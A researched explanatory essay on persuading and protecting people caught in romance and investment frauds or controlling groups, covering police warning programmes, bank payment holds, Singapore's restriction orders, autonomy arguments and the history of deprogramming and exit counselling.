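Her main mistake came before any of the warnings, when she took the man's behavior as evidence that he was honest. A full-time fraudster also writes every day and sends flowers, and may repay a small loan to get a larger one. If all five things she relied on are just as likely from a fraudster as from an honest man, they should have left her at even odds, and the officer's warning would then leave her only 11% sure of him. Explaining how fraudsters produce such evidence may therefore help more than repeating the warning more forcefully. If the explanation makes her discount only two of the five, the officer's warning brings her down to 50%.

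The critic doesn't have to convince the victim completely. If she is 80% sure the man is genuine, she still sees a one-in-five chance of losing whatever she sends next, which is a good reason to wait a week and check. Waiting also carries a risk if she expects the man to leave her over it, so the check should be one that a genuine partner would pass easily.

This account fits targets who have few doubts, and it predicts that strong independent evidence will change their minds. It fits Booth less well, because she half knew that Donnie did not exist but kept paying.

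### What happened when officials made contact

The FBI and the US Secret Service launched Operation Level Up in January 2024. Agents use public transaction records and help from cryptocurrency firms to trace cryptocurrency backwards from wallets that receive stolen money. They then phone people who appear to be victims of an ongoing fraud. Ward reports that Julia MacBeth, an FBI supervisor, told reporters that agents were "trying to disrupt everything that they [the victims] believe is true".

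More than three-quarters of the people FBI agents notify have not yet realized they are being defrauded. The share was 78% in 2025 and, according to the law firm Orrick (2025), 77% from the program's launch to the end of June 2025. These figures don't measure how many people believed the agent or stopped paying.

The FBI also lists individual successes, including a man who was about to cash out $750,000 of retirement savings and a woman who was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. These cases are more convincing than the total for money saved because the victims had definite plans, though the FBI naturally chose its best examples. In November, the Justice Department (2026) quoted the FBI's director as saying that Operation Blackout, the bureau's campaign against scam centres, had directly warned over 11,000 Americans and prevented more than $690 million in losses. That is about $63,000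 a person, close to Level Up's earlier averages. The announcement doesn't mention a comparison group.

The FBI could create a comparison group without refusing anyone help. If agents had more names than they could phone in a week, they could call people in random order and compare payments by those they had already reached with payments by those still waiting.

In Western Australia's Project Sunbird, police searched financial records for people sending money to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. They excluded transfers that looked like business payments or help for relatives. According to WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird*, most of the remaining senders were in fake relationships with someone they had met online. The state's consumer-protection agency sent a letter to each sender's household and, if the payments continued, a second letter addressed to the sender by name.

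Between March 2013 and July 2014, the agency sent 1,969 first letters. According to The Conversation's *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim*, 66% of the recipients stopped sending money to the five countries and another 14% sent less, based on a comparison of the three months before and after the letter. Of those who carried on and got a second letter, 44% stopped and 33% sent less. Two recipients told police they had been on the verge of suicide before the letter came.

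WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review* gives higher figures for 2014–15. In the three months after a first letter, 78% stopped, but this fell to 72% with longer monitoring. For a second letter, the corresponding figures were 62% and 50%. If those two figures describe the same people, about one in five of those who stopped after a second letter later started again.

Nobody knows how many victims would have stopped without a letter. Some run out of money, and others discover the fraud themselves. "Stopped" also means only that police saw no more transfers to five countries. The QUT Crime and Justice Research Centre describes a shift towards payments into Australian accounts, often belonging to people who don't realise they are passing on stolen money. A victim who switched to paying into such an account would be counted as having stopped.

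Reported losses to relationship scams in the state fell by 55% between 2014 and 2015, from A$10.9 million to A$4.9 million, and WA ScamNet gives Sunbird some of the credit. Losses to all other scams fell by only 18% over the same period, so Sunbird may have made a difference. But the relationship scam figures come from only 164 victims in 2014 and 98 in 2015, and a few very large losses could account for much of the change.

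An American trial shows how much a comparison group matters. Langton and colleagues worked with the US Postal Inspection Service, which intercepts envelopes of money mailed to scammers. They randomly assigned 2,253 households that had sent such envelopes to receive no warning, one letter, or the letter followed by several "Fraud Fighter" mailings. Inspectors then spent four months watching for new payments.

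| Contact | No further payment seen | Same figure without contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunbird, first letter, 2014–15 | 78% at three months, 72% later | Unknown |
| Sunbird, second letter, 2014–15 | 62% at three months, 50% later | Unknown |
| US mail fraud, one letter | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| US mail fraud, repeated mailings | 76.5% | 71.4% |
| Operation Level Up | Not published | Unknown |

Inspectors saw no further payment from 74% of the households they sent a single letter. The same was true of 71% of the households without a letter, and the difference of about two percentage points could easily be chance. If the inspectors had written to everyone, they could have announced that 74% of victims stopped after one letter. Sunbird may have a much larger effect, since people who send money to a supposed fiancé might otherwise keep paying steadily, but its published percentages can't show that.

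The repeated mailings did better, with a reduction of five percentage points (p = 0.029), or about one household in 20, reported in *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026). The final report gives the relative reduction as 17.9%, which matches its table, while a conference abstract, *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), gives 22.4%. Some of the mailings arrived during the monitoring period, so the effect may fade once they stop. The households received different material as well as more of it, and the difference in results between one letter and several was small enough to be chance.

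Most of the households in the trial had also appeared in the scammers' old customer files. Among these long-term victims, 31.6% of those who got no warning paid again, compared with 25.6% of those who got the repeated mailings. So even people who have paid for years can respond to a warning, at least when they have no personal tie to the scammer.

### Choosing who speaks and what to say

It is usually better to speak with the target alone, so that she can change her mind without an audience. A family meeting can push her into defending the manipulator, and she may then avoid everyone who was there. Sunbird's first letter went to the household, so it might have brought in a helpful husband or exposed a secret to a hostile one. But private conversations also let the target tell each relative a different story. If her accounts don't match, the relatives should compare notes and then have one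 person talk to her.

Evidence works best when the target can check it herself. A relative can first ask what would convince her that something was wrong, then agree with her on a test before the manipulator has a chance to explain the result away. With an investment, she could try to withdraw all the money. It also helps to tell her beforehand that if the site demands a fee or a tax before paying out, it is a fraud.

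Showing the target evidence goes wrong when she sends it to the manipulator, as Booth did with the photographs. A relative may notice her coming back a few hours later with a complete explanation in somebody else's style. If a relative's questions sound like a trap, her answers get shorter and she begins to ask why they want to know. At that point it is better for the relative to say openly what worries them.

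In *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, Langton and DeLiema (2025) advise adult protective services staff to avoid blaming the victim, be firm and direct, explain scammers' tactics with empathy, and remind people that they can help others. In the trial, the inspectors asked recipients for advice to pass on to other Americans, which gave them a more dignified role than victim. Only 5 of the 38 people who answered a question about the advice card said they had returned it.

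Recipients did not seem to resent the warnings much. Anger at the postal inspector made up about 4% of the feelings they reported and embarrassment about 10%, while relief made up 17%. But only about a third of respondents remembered the letter, and offended recipients may have thrown the survey away.

A relative might say, "I may be wrong about him, and it's your decision. Can we check one thing before you send any more?" An officer who has traced the payments should state the facts more firmly: "This account has taken money from other people. Please look up our number yourself and ring me back." Either warning was too tactful if the target later describes the conversation as a chat about being careful online.

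There is little evidence on exactly how to word a warning. The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers* summarises an Australian test of letters that described the risk in terms of gains or losses. Risky transfers fell by 75% after the letters, but no wording was clearly better than another.

**One conversation or several.** The American trial and the Sunbird relapses both support staying in touch, and one bank did this by calling a customer 11 times. After a single confrontation, the target may promise to stop and then pay from another account. If she is still short of money a month later, she has probably broken the promise. Repeated warnings go wrong when they become all the two of you talk about. She takes longer to return calls or starts to see you only when other people are present, so most visits should be about something else.

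The Bayesian example implies that the best messenger is someone the target would not expect to object unless something was wrong. A friend who liked the new boyfriend at first is more persuasive than a brother who has disliked every boyfriend. Practitioners in GASA's *What Really Works in Preventing Fraud Against Older Adults?* also say that older people respond best to someone they trust, such as a relative, a community organisation or the police, though this is professional opinion rather than experimental evidence. If the target starts to discuss the messenger's motives, for instance by saying that her son only wants his inheritance, the messenger should step back and ask someone with nothing to gain to speak to her instead.

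Police officers have authority, but fraudsters impersonate them. The FBI has warned that scammers create fake profiles of its staff to reach victims who have begun to suspect fraud. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, a study of a Danish bank's warning message, notes that it is odd for a bank or the police to tell people not to trust callers who claim to be from a bank or the police. FBI agents give the people they call a way to verify the agents' identity, but the target is safer still if she looks up the agency's number herself. Detectives in Western Australia went further and planned home visits to 20 people in Broome who had sent A$76,684 between them, according to SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'*.

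How a warning is delivered may matter as much as who delivers it. The College of Policing's *Fraud victim crime prevention RCT* describes a British trial that randomly assigns fraud victims to get advice through a website, a video, a phone call or the standard letter. The trial measures, among other things, whether they become victims again within 12 months. The results will be useful for preventing repeat fraud, but they may not apply to people who still trust the person deceiving them, because victims who have reported a crime to the police already know that they were deceived.

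The target needs a way to change her mind later without hearing "I told you so". A relative, such as a sister, can tell her to ring at any hour, even if she has sent more money, and can keep inviting her to dinner. The target may take this as approval and tell other people that her sister now accepts the manipulator, or ask her sister for a loan. The sister should say plainly that she won't lend money or pass it on, and that the invitation still stands. If the target is about to send a large payment, the sister should call the bank that day, even if the target then won't speak to her for a while.

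## Holding money and calling a trusted contact

A bank may not act on a relative's warning. In one romance fraud that the FCA reviewed, the victim's father went to a local branch and reported the fraud and his child's vulnerabilities, but the branch did nothing. The fraud continued for nearly 18 months, and the victim lost a total of £121,000. The victim may have lost some of that money before the father's report, but the bank had many later chances to step in.

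Firms told relatives in such cases that they were not authorised on the account. But an employee can still write down what a relative says, check the payments and ring the customer, without telling the relative anything about the account. The FCA says it may also be appropriate for a firm to talk to a relative or friend who has no formal authority if there are signs of fraud or coercion, or doubts about the customer's understanding, as long as the firm follows data-protection law.

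### From an alert to a court order

The table runs from the least to the most intrusive measure. Each row describes one country's rules, and the details differ elsewhere.

| Measure | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | How to challenge it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert to a trusted contact (US brokers) | The firm | A concern about exploitation or health, or a customer it can't reach | Usually one conversation | The customer can name someone else |
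| Delayed payment (UK) | The bank or payment firm | Reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has defrauded the payer | Up to four business days | Complain to the firm, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service |
| Hold on an investment account (US) | The firm | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the customer | Up to 55 business days, or longer if a state agency asks | A state regulator or court can end it |
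| Restriction order (Singapore) | The police | Reasonable belief that the person will give money to a scammer, and that the order is necessary | 30 days, with up to five extensions | Appeal to the Commissioner of Police |
| Court-appointed decision-maker (England and Wales) | A judge | Evidence that an impairment of the mind or brain leaves the person unable to make the decisions | As long as the court orders | Appeal, or ask the court to change or end the appointment |

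A court-appointed decision-maker takes over some or all of a person's finances. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an unwise decision does not in itself show that someone lacks capacity. A court would therefore probably refuse to appoint anyone for a woman who runs her affairs well but is wrong about one man. The measure better suits people with dementia or a serious mental illness. A lasting power of attorney serves the same purpose less intrusively, because people choose in advance who will manage their money if they lose capacity.

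### Naming someone in advance

A trusted contact is someone a customer names in advance, whom a firm may alert if it is worried. The contact gets no control over the account. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers, and under its Rule 4512 they must make reasonable efforts to obtain a contact's name when an individual opens an account. In a 2024 survey cited in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), 42% of investors said they had named a contact, up from 38% in 2021, and 53% said they had not. About half of those without a contact were willing to name one, which would raise the share to about 68% if they all did.

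With a trusted contact on file, the retired sportswriter's financial adviser would have had someone to call about the unusual withdrawals. Staff can simply tell the contact that the customer may be the target of a scam and suggest that the two of them talk.

It is best to name a trusted contact before any manipulator appears, since a target who chooses one six months into a false romance may choose somebody the manipulator approves of. Members of Singapore's state pension fund can have notifications about important transactions copied to up to two people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). These contacts hear about a withdrawal even if no employee finds it suspicious, but the member gives up more privacy.

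Sometimes the obvious person to name as a trusted contact is the exploiter. ThinkAdvisor's *Stop Financial Crimes Against Older Americans* (2018) cites the case of the philanthropist Brooke Astor, whose son was convicted of defrauding her after her grandson turned him in. In a sample of 1,051 American reports of elder financial exploitation, 36% involved a relative, 25% a caregiver and 51% a stranger. (Some reports named more than one type of suspect.) The average loss was $50,200 when the victim knew the suspect and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger.

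If the trusted contact is the person exploiting the customer, they learn from the firm's alert that it has noticed, and can coach the customer or hurry the next withdrawal. Staff should therefore speak to the customer alone and check who benefits from the payment before they alert the contact. American firms have no duty to call a contact they suspect. Customers can reduce the risk by naming two contacts who are not close to each other, at least one of whom does not live with them, handle their money or expect to inherit it.

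### Holding the payment

FINRA's Rule 2165 lets a broker hold a withdrawal or a securities transaction if the broker reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer or will try to. The customer must be 65 or older, or an adult with an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. Jean Booth would not have qualified, because she was 43 and, as far as anyone knew, in good health.

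The rule allows a broker to place a hold but doesn't require it. A broker that places one must start an internal review and, within two business days, tell the customer and, unless it suspects them, the trusted contact. It can hold the money for 15 business days, and for another 10 if the review supports its suspicion. It can add 30 more if it has reported the case to a state authority or a court, for a total of 55 business days, or 11 weeks.

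By the end of 2020, 30 states had similar laws, based on a model that state securities regulators adopted in 2016. These laws let brokers and investment advisers call a trusted contact and delay a withdrawal, and require them to report the results of their investigation to state officials. Only five of the 30 states expressly covered every type of financial professional, so an American's ordinary bank account may be less protected than her retirement savings. In December 2024, federal and state regulators issued a joint statement to banks about elder exploitation, but it set no new standards (Krebs, Hartman and Stabile, 2025, *2 Practical Ways For Banks To Battle Elder Financial Abuse*).

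The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects financial firms and their trained staff from being sued for reporting suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to the authorities, provided they act in good faith and with reasonable care. It does not give them power to hold money, and its protection does not cover calls to a customer's relatives, since these are not reports to the authorities.

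In January 2026, FINRA proposed extending the maximum hold under its rules to 145 business days, or 29 weeks, because firms had complained that adult protective services often had not finished investigating after 55. It also proposed a "speed bump", a short delay for customers of any age whom the firm reasonably believes to be victims of fraud. On 13 August, FINRA (2026) filed revised proposals with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose approval they need. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*, the filing lengthened the speed bump from five business days to ten. The speed bump could matter more for romance and investment fraud than the longer holds, because it would cover people like Booth.

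The securities industry is divided over the longer holds. SIFMA, a trade association, supported them in its response, *FINRA Regulatory Notice 26-02*, while the American Securities Association objected to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong.

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment within the UK for up to four business days after receiving the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. They must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, and they are liable for any interest or charges it causes. Four days is enough time for a specialist to call twice and for the police to visit, but it would have been too short for the customer whose bank called 11 times over six weeks.

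British firms can also restrict an account for longer while still letting the customer buy groceries. Some that the FCA reviewed had limited new payees, set daily transfer limits or blocked online banking so that the customer had to phone to make a payment.

### What the American state laws achieved

Because states adopted the model provisions at different times, Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, could compare the change in case numbers after a state's law took effect with the change over the same period in states without one. This method, staggered difference-in-differences, removes both nationwide trends and fixed differences between states. It assumes that case numbers in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the laws. Carlin and colleagues found that neither earlier case numbers nor the size of the elderly population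 predicted when a state would act, which makes the assumption more believable.

The monthly number of suspected cases that financial professionals reported to the US Treasury fell by 3% of a standard deviation by the first year and by 7% by the second. A standard deviation measures how widely the counts vary, so this doesn't mean there were 7% fewer cases. Another version of the paper by Carlin and colleagues, with somewhat different estimates, also gives the falls in numbers of cases. In that version, there were 0.3 fewer cases per county per month by the second year (7% of a standard deviation) and 0.6 fewer by the fourth (15%), so one standard deviation was about four cases a month. A fall of 0.3 cases is 3% for a county that would otherwise have had ten a month and 15% for one that would have had two.

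*Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020), an early version of the study, estimates that suspected cases fell by 4% to 6%. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a university summary, says the laws cut abuse by 15%, but that may well be the 15% of a standard deviation with the unit left out. A fall of around 5% would still be a good result for a law that mostly allows people to make a phone call.

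Fewer reports don't necessarily mean less abuse, because a broker who calls a trusted contact and learns that a withdrawal is for a new roof has no reason to file a report. But Carlin and colleagues also found a significant drop in financial crimes against older people in data that local police send to the FBI, and brokers ruling out innocent withdrawals can't explain that drop.

Carlin and colleagues found a larger reduction in areas where older people were more isolated, as measured by Facebook connections and the number of religious congregations. Because these measures describe areas, they can't show that the isolated individuals were the ones who benefited. The data also mix scams with theft by relatives. A nephew might give up if he hears that the broker may call his aunt's neighbour, and Bole (2025) reports that financial professionals did tell families about the laws. A fraudster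 overseas is less likely to hear about the laws or be deterred by them.

Holds may account for little of the effect. The head of Alabama's securities division told Carlin and colleagues that firms settle nine out of ten cases by reaching out to a trusted contact and treat a hold as a last resort.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's police can order all the major banks to stop a person's payments. The Protection from Scams Act took effect on 1 July 2025, and the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) explains how it works. An officer must reasonably believe that the person will give money to a scammer or borrow for a scammer's benefit, and that an order is necessary to protect them. The police must also have tried other ways to convince the person. They then send the order to seven large banks, and to a smaller one if they suspect the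 person will use it.

The order blocks transfers, loans, and the use of cash machines and credit cards. The person can apply to the police for money to live on and pay bills. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for a total of about six months. The person or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

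The police had issued 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, two had reached the maximum length, and the police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk. Ten of the 12 people had asked for living expenses, and the police had approved their requests. By 30 June, the police had issued 18 orders in total.

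That is far fewer than the government had forecast. In January 2025, a minister expected five to ten orders a month, which would have made 60 to 120 in the first year (Sun, 2025, *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*). The police may have persuaded more people than they expected, or they may be reluctant to use such a strong power. Nobody can easily tell which, because the police were not tracking how many targets they had spoken to or how often those conversations worked.

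An order can also affect the target's spouse, because it applies to all joint accounts. Sun said that the ministry would have preferred to exempt those on which every holder must approve a payment, since a scammer can't easily empty them, but the banks told the ministry that this would be difficult to carry out. The banks also said that allowing automatic bill payments would require significant changes to their systems.

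Singapore's Parliament unanimously passed amendments on 9 September 2026 (AsiaOne, *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities not prevented from*, 2026). The amendments leave restriction orders almost unchanged. The *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026) requires banks to give the police contact details for everyone the police must notify about an order. Members of parliament again asked for partial restrictions, but the minister in charge said they were not necessary for now (Goh, *Second Reading of Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, 2026).

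Most of the new powers concern accounts that scammers use. Once the amendments are in force, the police will be able to have a suspicious account disabled for 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more. They will also be able to restrict services to people who pass on stolen money, known as money mules, for up to three years. First-time mules will generally be restricted for one year, during which they can still bank over the counter. Some mules are also targets, as Elizabeth was when she forwarded Booth's money. Goh promised penalties in proportion to blame, but the police will have to tell deceived mules from willing ones, and Goh expects scammers to coach mules on appealing.

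### The woman who believed in Elon Musk

The first restriction order was for a 75-year-old woman who believed she was helping Elon Musk save his business. The Star's *Elon Musk ‘needed’ her to save his business* (2026) describes how scammers impersonated him in late-night messages and AI-generated video calls. Over three years she sent them about S$600,000 from an account she shared with her husband, usually S$1,000 or S$2,000 at a time so the bank would not notice.

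In April 2025 she tried to send S$67,000, which alarmed her bank, and the police told her daughters. Neither her daughters nor the police could convince her. According to Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026), she kept trying to send money, including from her family's accounts, until the police issued the order on 10 July.

She then contacted an estate agent about selling her flat. When her husband of 50 years refused to sell, she told him she wanted a divorce. The order covered her bank accounts but not the flat, which was worth about S$2 million, so his refusal may have protected more money than the order did.

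Doctors diagnosed her with psychosis in late 2025. When the order reached its limit on 5 January 2026, she still believed in Musk and spoke to him. But her daughters had been able to plan the family's finances, and her husband had his heart surgery that month. One daughter called the order "the best thing that has ever happened to our family". Because of their mother's illness, the daughters could also activate a lasting power of attorney and manage her money.

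This case shows that an order can protect a target's savings without changing the target's belief. It is a poor guide to targets who are not ill, because their relatives could not take over in the same way.

"Charlie", a man in his seventies, is probably more typical. He had put S$8,000, most of his savings, into a fake trading app. An officer spent more than two weeks trying to persuade him and then issued an order in November 2025. Charlie could see S$80,000 of "profits" on his screen and did not understand why the police had restricted his account. He changed his mind in January, when he tried to withdraw the money and couldn't. The order had not persuaded him either, but it limited what he could lose before then.

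### Whose money is it?

The case against holds and restrictions appeals to autonomy, the right to run one's own life. Its supporters can set it out in four steps:

1. Adults of sound mind may do what they like with their own money, including waste it.
2. A person in a false romance or a fake investment is usually of sound mind.
3. A hold prevents her from doing what she has decided to do.
4. Her payment does not harm anyone else enough to justify stopping it.

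If all four are true, a bank or the police may warn her but should not stop her.

It is hard to deny that the target is usually of sound mind. Many targets hold jobs and manage the rest of their lives, and treating belief in a fraudster as proof of incapacity would put many people under the control of a court. A defender of payment holds has a stronger case by accepting this and questioning whether the payment is really what she has decided on.

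In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, pulling him back does not really infringe his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, the woman in Singapore wanted to help Elon Musk and did not want to give S$67,000 to a stranger. A hold stopped a payment she didn't mean to make.

Mill added that when the danger is uncertain, others should usually only warn the man and let him decide. But a warning doesn't correct the target's mistake if months of false evidence lead her to disbelieve it. She still thinks there is no fraudster, so she has not accepted the risk of paying one. This is a reply to critics who say that she has already been warned, often several times.

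That reply could justify too much intervention, because the police might think that a man who gives his savings to a small church is also mistaken about the facts. A reasonable limit is to act only on facts that an outsider can check, such as whether the payee is who he claims to be or whether the trading platform exists. A donation to a church that openly asks for money would then go through, even if the church's prophecies are false.

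Other people can also lose from the payment. The savings in the Musk case belonged to a husband who needed surgery. *Singapore passes Bill to control bank accounts of scam victims*, a Straits Times article by David Sun (2025), mentions victims who ignored all advice, lost their money and then asked the government for financial assistance. Such losses are a good reason to protect a spouse's share, but a weaker reason to freeze the rest, because people also impoverish their families through gambling and bad businesses, and the police do not freeze their accounts.

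Hazel Poa, a member of Singapore's parliament, suggested letting people opt out of restriction orders. But a scammer would tell the target to opt out. Parliament could allow only people who opted out before any suspicion arose, and make the choice take effect several months later. People who value their independence could then keep it, and a scammer would gain little from coaching them.

People can also agree to protection in advance. By 30 June 2026, about 589,000 bank customers in Singapore had used a feature called Money Lock to put nearly S$49 billion of savings out of reach of online banking. The feature is mainly meant to stop thieves who break into an account, and a determined target of manipulation could undo the lock. But it would slow her down, and she would have less reason to resent a limit she had chosen herself.

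The autonomy objection is weak against a hold of a few days, which barely inconveniences an honest customer and gives a deceived one time to check. It is much stronger against six months without a bank card. For a long restriction, the police should have evidence about the payee that they can show to the target, and someone outside the police should hear the appeal. Singapore's law does not fully meet either condition, because an officer needs only a reasonable belief and the appeal goes to the head of the same force.

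### When the hold ends and she still believes

A restriction order in Singapore expires after its last extension, even if the person still intends to pay. Sun told parliament that "we cannot handhold the victim indefinitely" and that responsibility then lies with the individual. The time limit respects the victim's autonomy, but it also means the scammer can wait for the order to expire.

One firm in the FCA's review closed a victim's account after every other attempt to intervene had failed, having first considered whether closure would cause further harm. A customer whose account is closed can open another at a bank that doesn't know about the fraud, so keeping the old account open with a low daily limit and regular reviews will often be safer. Another firm reviewed a victim's account every week for two months.

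Relatives should use the first days of a hold to prepare for its end. They can suggest a test withdrawal straight away, which might have spared Charlie two months of false belief. A husband can move his share of the savings into his own name and find out whether his wife could sell or borrow against their home without him. The target may also agree to a compromise. In an example Sun gave, the police might not issue an order if the victim agrees to let a sibling monitor their payments through a joint account.

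Before the hold ends, an employee should speak to the target once more and ask what she plans to do with the money. If she still means to send it, the bank can refuse payments to that payee and release the rest of her money. She may find another way to pay, but each extra step gives her another chance to have doubts, and her family will know when to call her.

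## Helping a relative leave a controlling group

A bank can hold a payment for a few days, but nobody has a similar power to delay an adult who is moving into a controlling group's house. In the 1970s, some American parents hired people to hold their adult children by force. The usual method today is exit counselling, a voluntary, prepared conversation that relatives arrange to give a group member information and a chance to reconsider.

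### From abduction to conversation

Deprogramming is an attempt to change a group member's beliefs, and in the past it often involved holding the person by force. Ted Patrick, a community-relations official in California, coined the word in 1971 after a group called the Children of God tried to convert his son and nephew. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes how deprogrammers or parents would grab a member, drive them to a prepared location and detain them there while a team argued against the group. Szimhart did this work himself and estimates that fewer than 10% of his roughly 300 cases involved force.

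Between 1975 and 1977, American judges commonly granted parents temporary conservatorships, which gave them legal control over an adult child. A foundation in Tucson, Arizona, removed more than 70 people from groups in little more than a year. In 1977, a California appeal court threw out several of these orders, and judges elsewhere became more cautious. Without an order, seizing an adult was often legally kidnapping.

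Szimhart faced criminal charges over a failed deprogramming in Idaho. He gave up forcible cases in 1991, and a jury later acquitted him. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) recounts that in 1987 a court convicted a committee member of FAIR, a British group for worried families, of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist. In the decisive American case, a young man named Jason Scott sued after resisting deprogramming in 1991. The court also held the Cult Awareness Network liable because one of its contacts had given Scott's mother the deprogrammer's name, and the judgment bankrupted the network.

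Deprogrammers moved away from force partly because of lawsuits. They also found that talking to Unification Church members without force often worked just as well, and did less damage to the family when it failed. Some counsellors were qualifying as psychologists or social workers and could have lost their careers by using force. By the 1980s and 1990s, many members had also spent decades in their groups and needed much longer conversations.

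Deprogramming was sometimes milder than its reputation suggests. One researcher who studied the five-day deprogramming of a Hare Krishna member found coercion only briefly, at the start. That coercion still mattered, because someone who has just been seized may not believe he is free to go.

### How a voluntary intervention works

Relatives should start by learning what the group teaches and asks of its members, and how their relative has changed since joining. Exit counsellors regard harmful change as the ethical justification for stepping in, and they are supposed to stop if the family can't point to any. Bardin's *Coping With Cult Involvement* has worksheets on the group and on the member's earlier identity and present situation, which a family can fill in without hiring anyone.

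The counsellor then prepares the family, often for two days or more, and may work on how the relatives talk to one another. Practitioners disagree about how much preparation families need. Two Americans, Patrick Ryan and Joseph Kelly, sometimes stay involved with a family for years, according to Killaloe Diocese's *Cults How to Help Someone To Leave* (2025).

The family should keep in touch with the member. The Open University's *How to get someone out of a cult* advises relatives to be curious and to avoid belittling her or telling her that she has joined a cult or been brainwashed. Relatives can ask how much money would be reasonable to spend on the group, or what she would do if it told her to stop seeing her family. If she has named a limit, she may notice when the group later crosses it.

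The family next arranges a conversation with a counsellor, most honestly by asking the member whether she would talk to someone who knows the group well. Some families tell the member about the counsellor only shortly before the visit, and some counsellors have pretended to meet the member by chance at a social event. The pretence may start a conversation, but it is manipulative, and a member who sees through it has good reason to distrust her family. In 1983 the leader of one group, The Way International, was warning followers that parents would trick them into such meetings.

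The discussions can last three or four days. A counsellor usually presents the relative's membership as a family problem and goes through documents about the group and its leader. A former member helps because they know the group's private vocabulary and can answer questions about the leader. Meeting someone who left and is doing well may also reassure a relative who was taught by the group that people who leave come to harm.

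The relative must be free to end the conversation at any time, so she keeps her phone and has her own way home. Without them, she could be unable to leave a remote cabin even if nobody locks her in. If she goes back to the group, the family can still thank her for coming and arrange another visit. A practitioner writing for ICSA (2015), an association concerned with such groups, reports that members usually appreciate these meetings, while families are disappointed because they had hoped the member would leave. The practitioner sees only members who still care what their families think, so other members may well react worse.

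Support has to continue after someone leaves. Former members can swing between their old and new outlooks for a while, and some need a job or somewhere to live. People interviewed for *Being in-between* said health services ignored their religious and existential questions and medication helped only partly. Those who received trauma-focused therapy found it life-changing, and they valued contact with other former members just as much. Relatives eager for life to return to normal should be careful not to rush decisions, because someone who has just left a controlling group may feel that her family is now controlling her.

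In one published case, an Australian called Rick Larsen hired Szimhart and Ryan in 1993 to talk to his wife Helen. They had been married for more than 20 years when she joined a small American group, the Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission, changed her name to "Xanthe" and moved more than 2,000 miles away. She left the group after the intervention, and the couple wrote a book about it. Such books probably overrepresent successful interventions, because couples are less likely to write about failed ones.

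Few families can get this kind of help. In 2002 a counsellor typically charged $500 to $750 a day, plus expenses, and no more than about six people in North America did the work full-time. Two evangelical critics complained in 1992 that fees above $20,000 a case were not unusual and that hardly anyone enforced ethical standards. Many more people hold occasional, shorter conversations with members. Kent and Szimhart think these can be quite effective when a member already has doubts.

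### Success rates and people who leave anyway

The psychologist Michael Langone published the best-known figures on deprogramming in 1984. He had printed a questionnaire in a newspaper for people worried about controlling groups, and 94 parents replied. They reported 62 forcible deprogrammings, which took 8.5 days on average. In 39 cases (63%), the person left the group at once. The other 23 went back, but six of them left later, so 45 of the 62 (73%) eventually left.

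Practitioners have claimed success rates of 75% to 80% or a little more. Neither their figures nor Langone's can show how much difference an intervention made. About 1,500 parents of members received the newspaper and only about 6% replied, and parents with a dramatic story may have been keener to do so. Ten of the 62 deprogrammings had led to lawsuits, a proportion Langone thought too high to be typical. The parents also supplied all the information, and many had paid for the deprogramming or risked prosecution over it.

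Practitioners who tally their own results also decide what counts as success, and they may never hear about a client who rejoins a year later. Exit counsellors also work mainly with members who have agreed to talk, and these members are probably more likely to leave than those who refuse.

Many people leave without any intervention. Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), discussing the same research, reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were still full-time members after two years, which means roughly six in ten joiners had left.

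If members left at a steady rate and 60% had gone after two years, about 37% would leave in the first year but only about 1% in any period of 8.5 days. In Langone's figures, 39 of 62 people left during the week or so in which someone was holding them. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so deprogramming probably did cause some departures. But many of those people might have left within a year or two anyway. Langone's eventual figure of 73% is not far above 60%, and it has no fixed time limit.

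The comparison is rough, because Barker studied new recruits. The former members in Langone's survey had spent an average of 28 months in their groups, and those still inside had spent almost seven years. People who have stayed that long probably leave more slowly, partly because they have given up so much money and time. Groups also differ. None of the 11 Divine Light Mission members in Langone's survey had left voluntarily.

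Another survey, of more than 400 former members, found that those who had been through deprogramming recovered in 14 months on average, compared with 24 months for the rest. Parents took this as scientific support for deprogramming, but the survey covered only people who had left, so it missed everyone who went back to their group after deprogramming and stayed. Barker saw members return from failed attempts "more fanatical than before" and less willing to trust their parents.

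### What relatives can learn from addiction treatment

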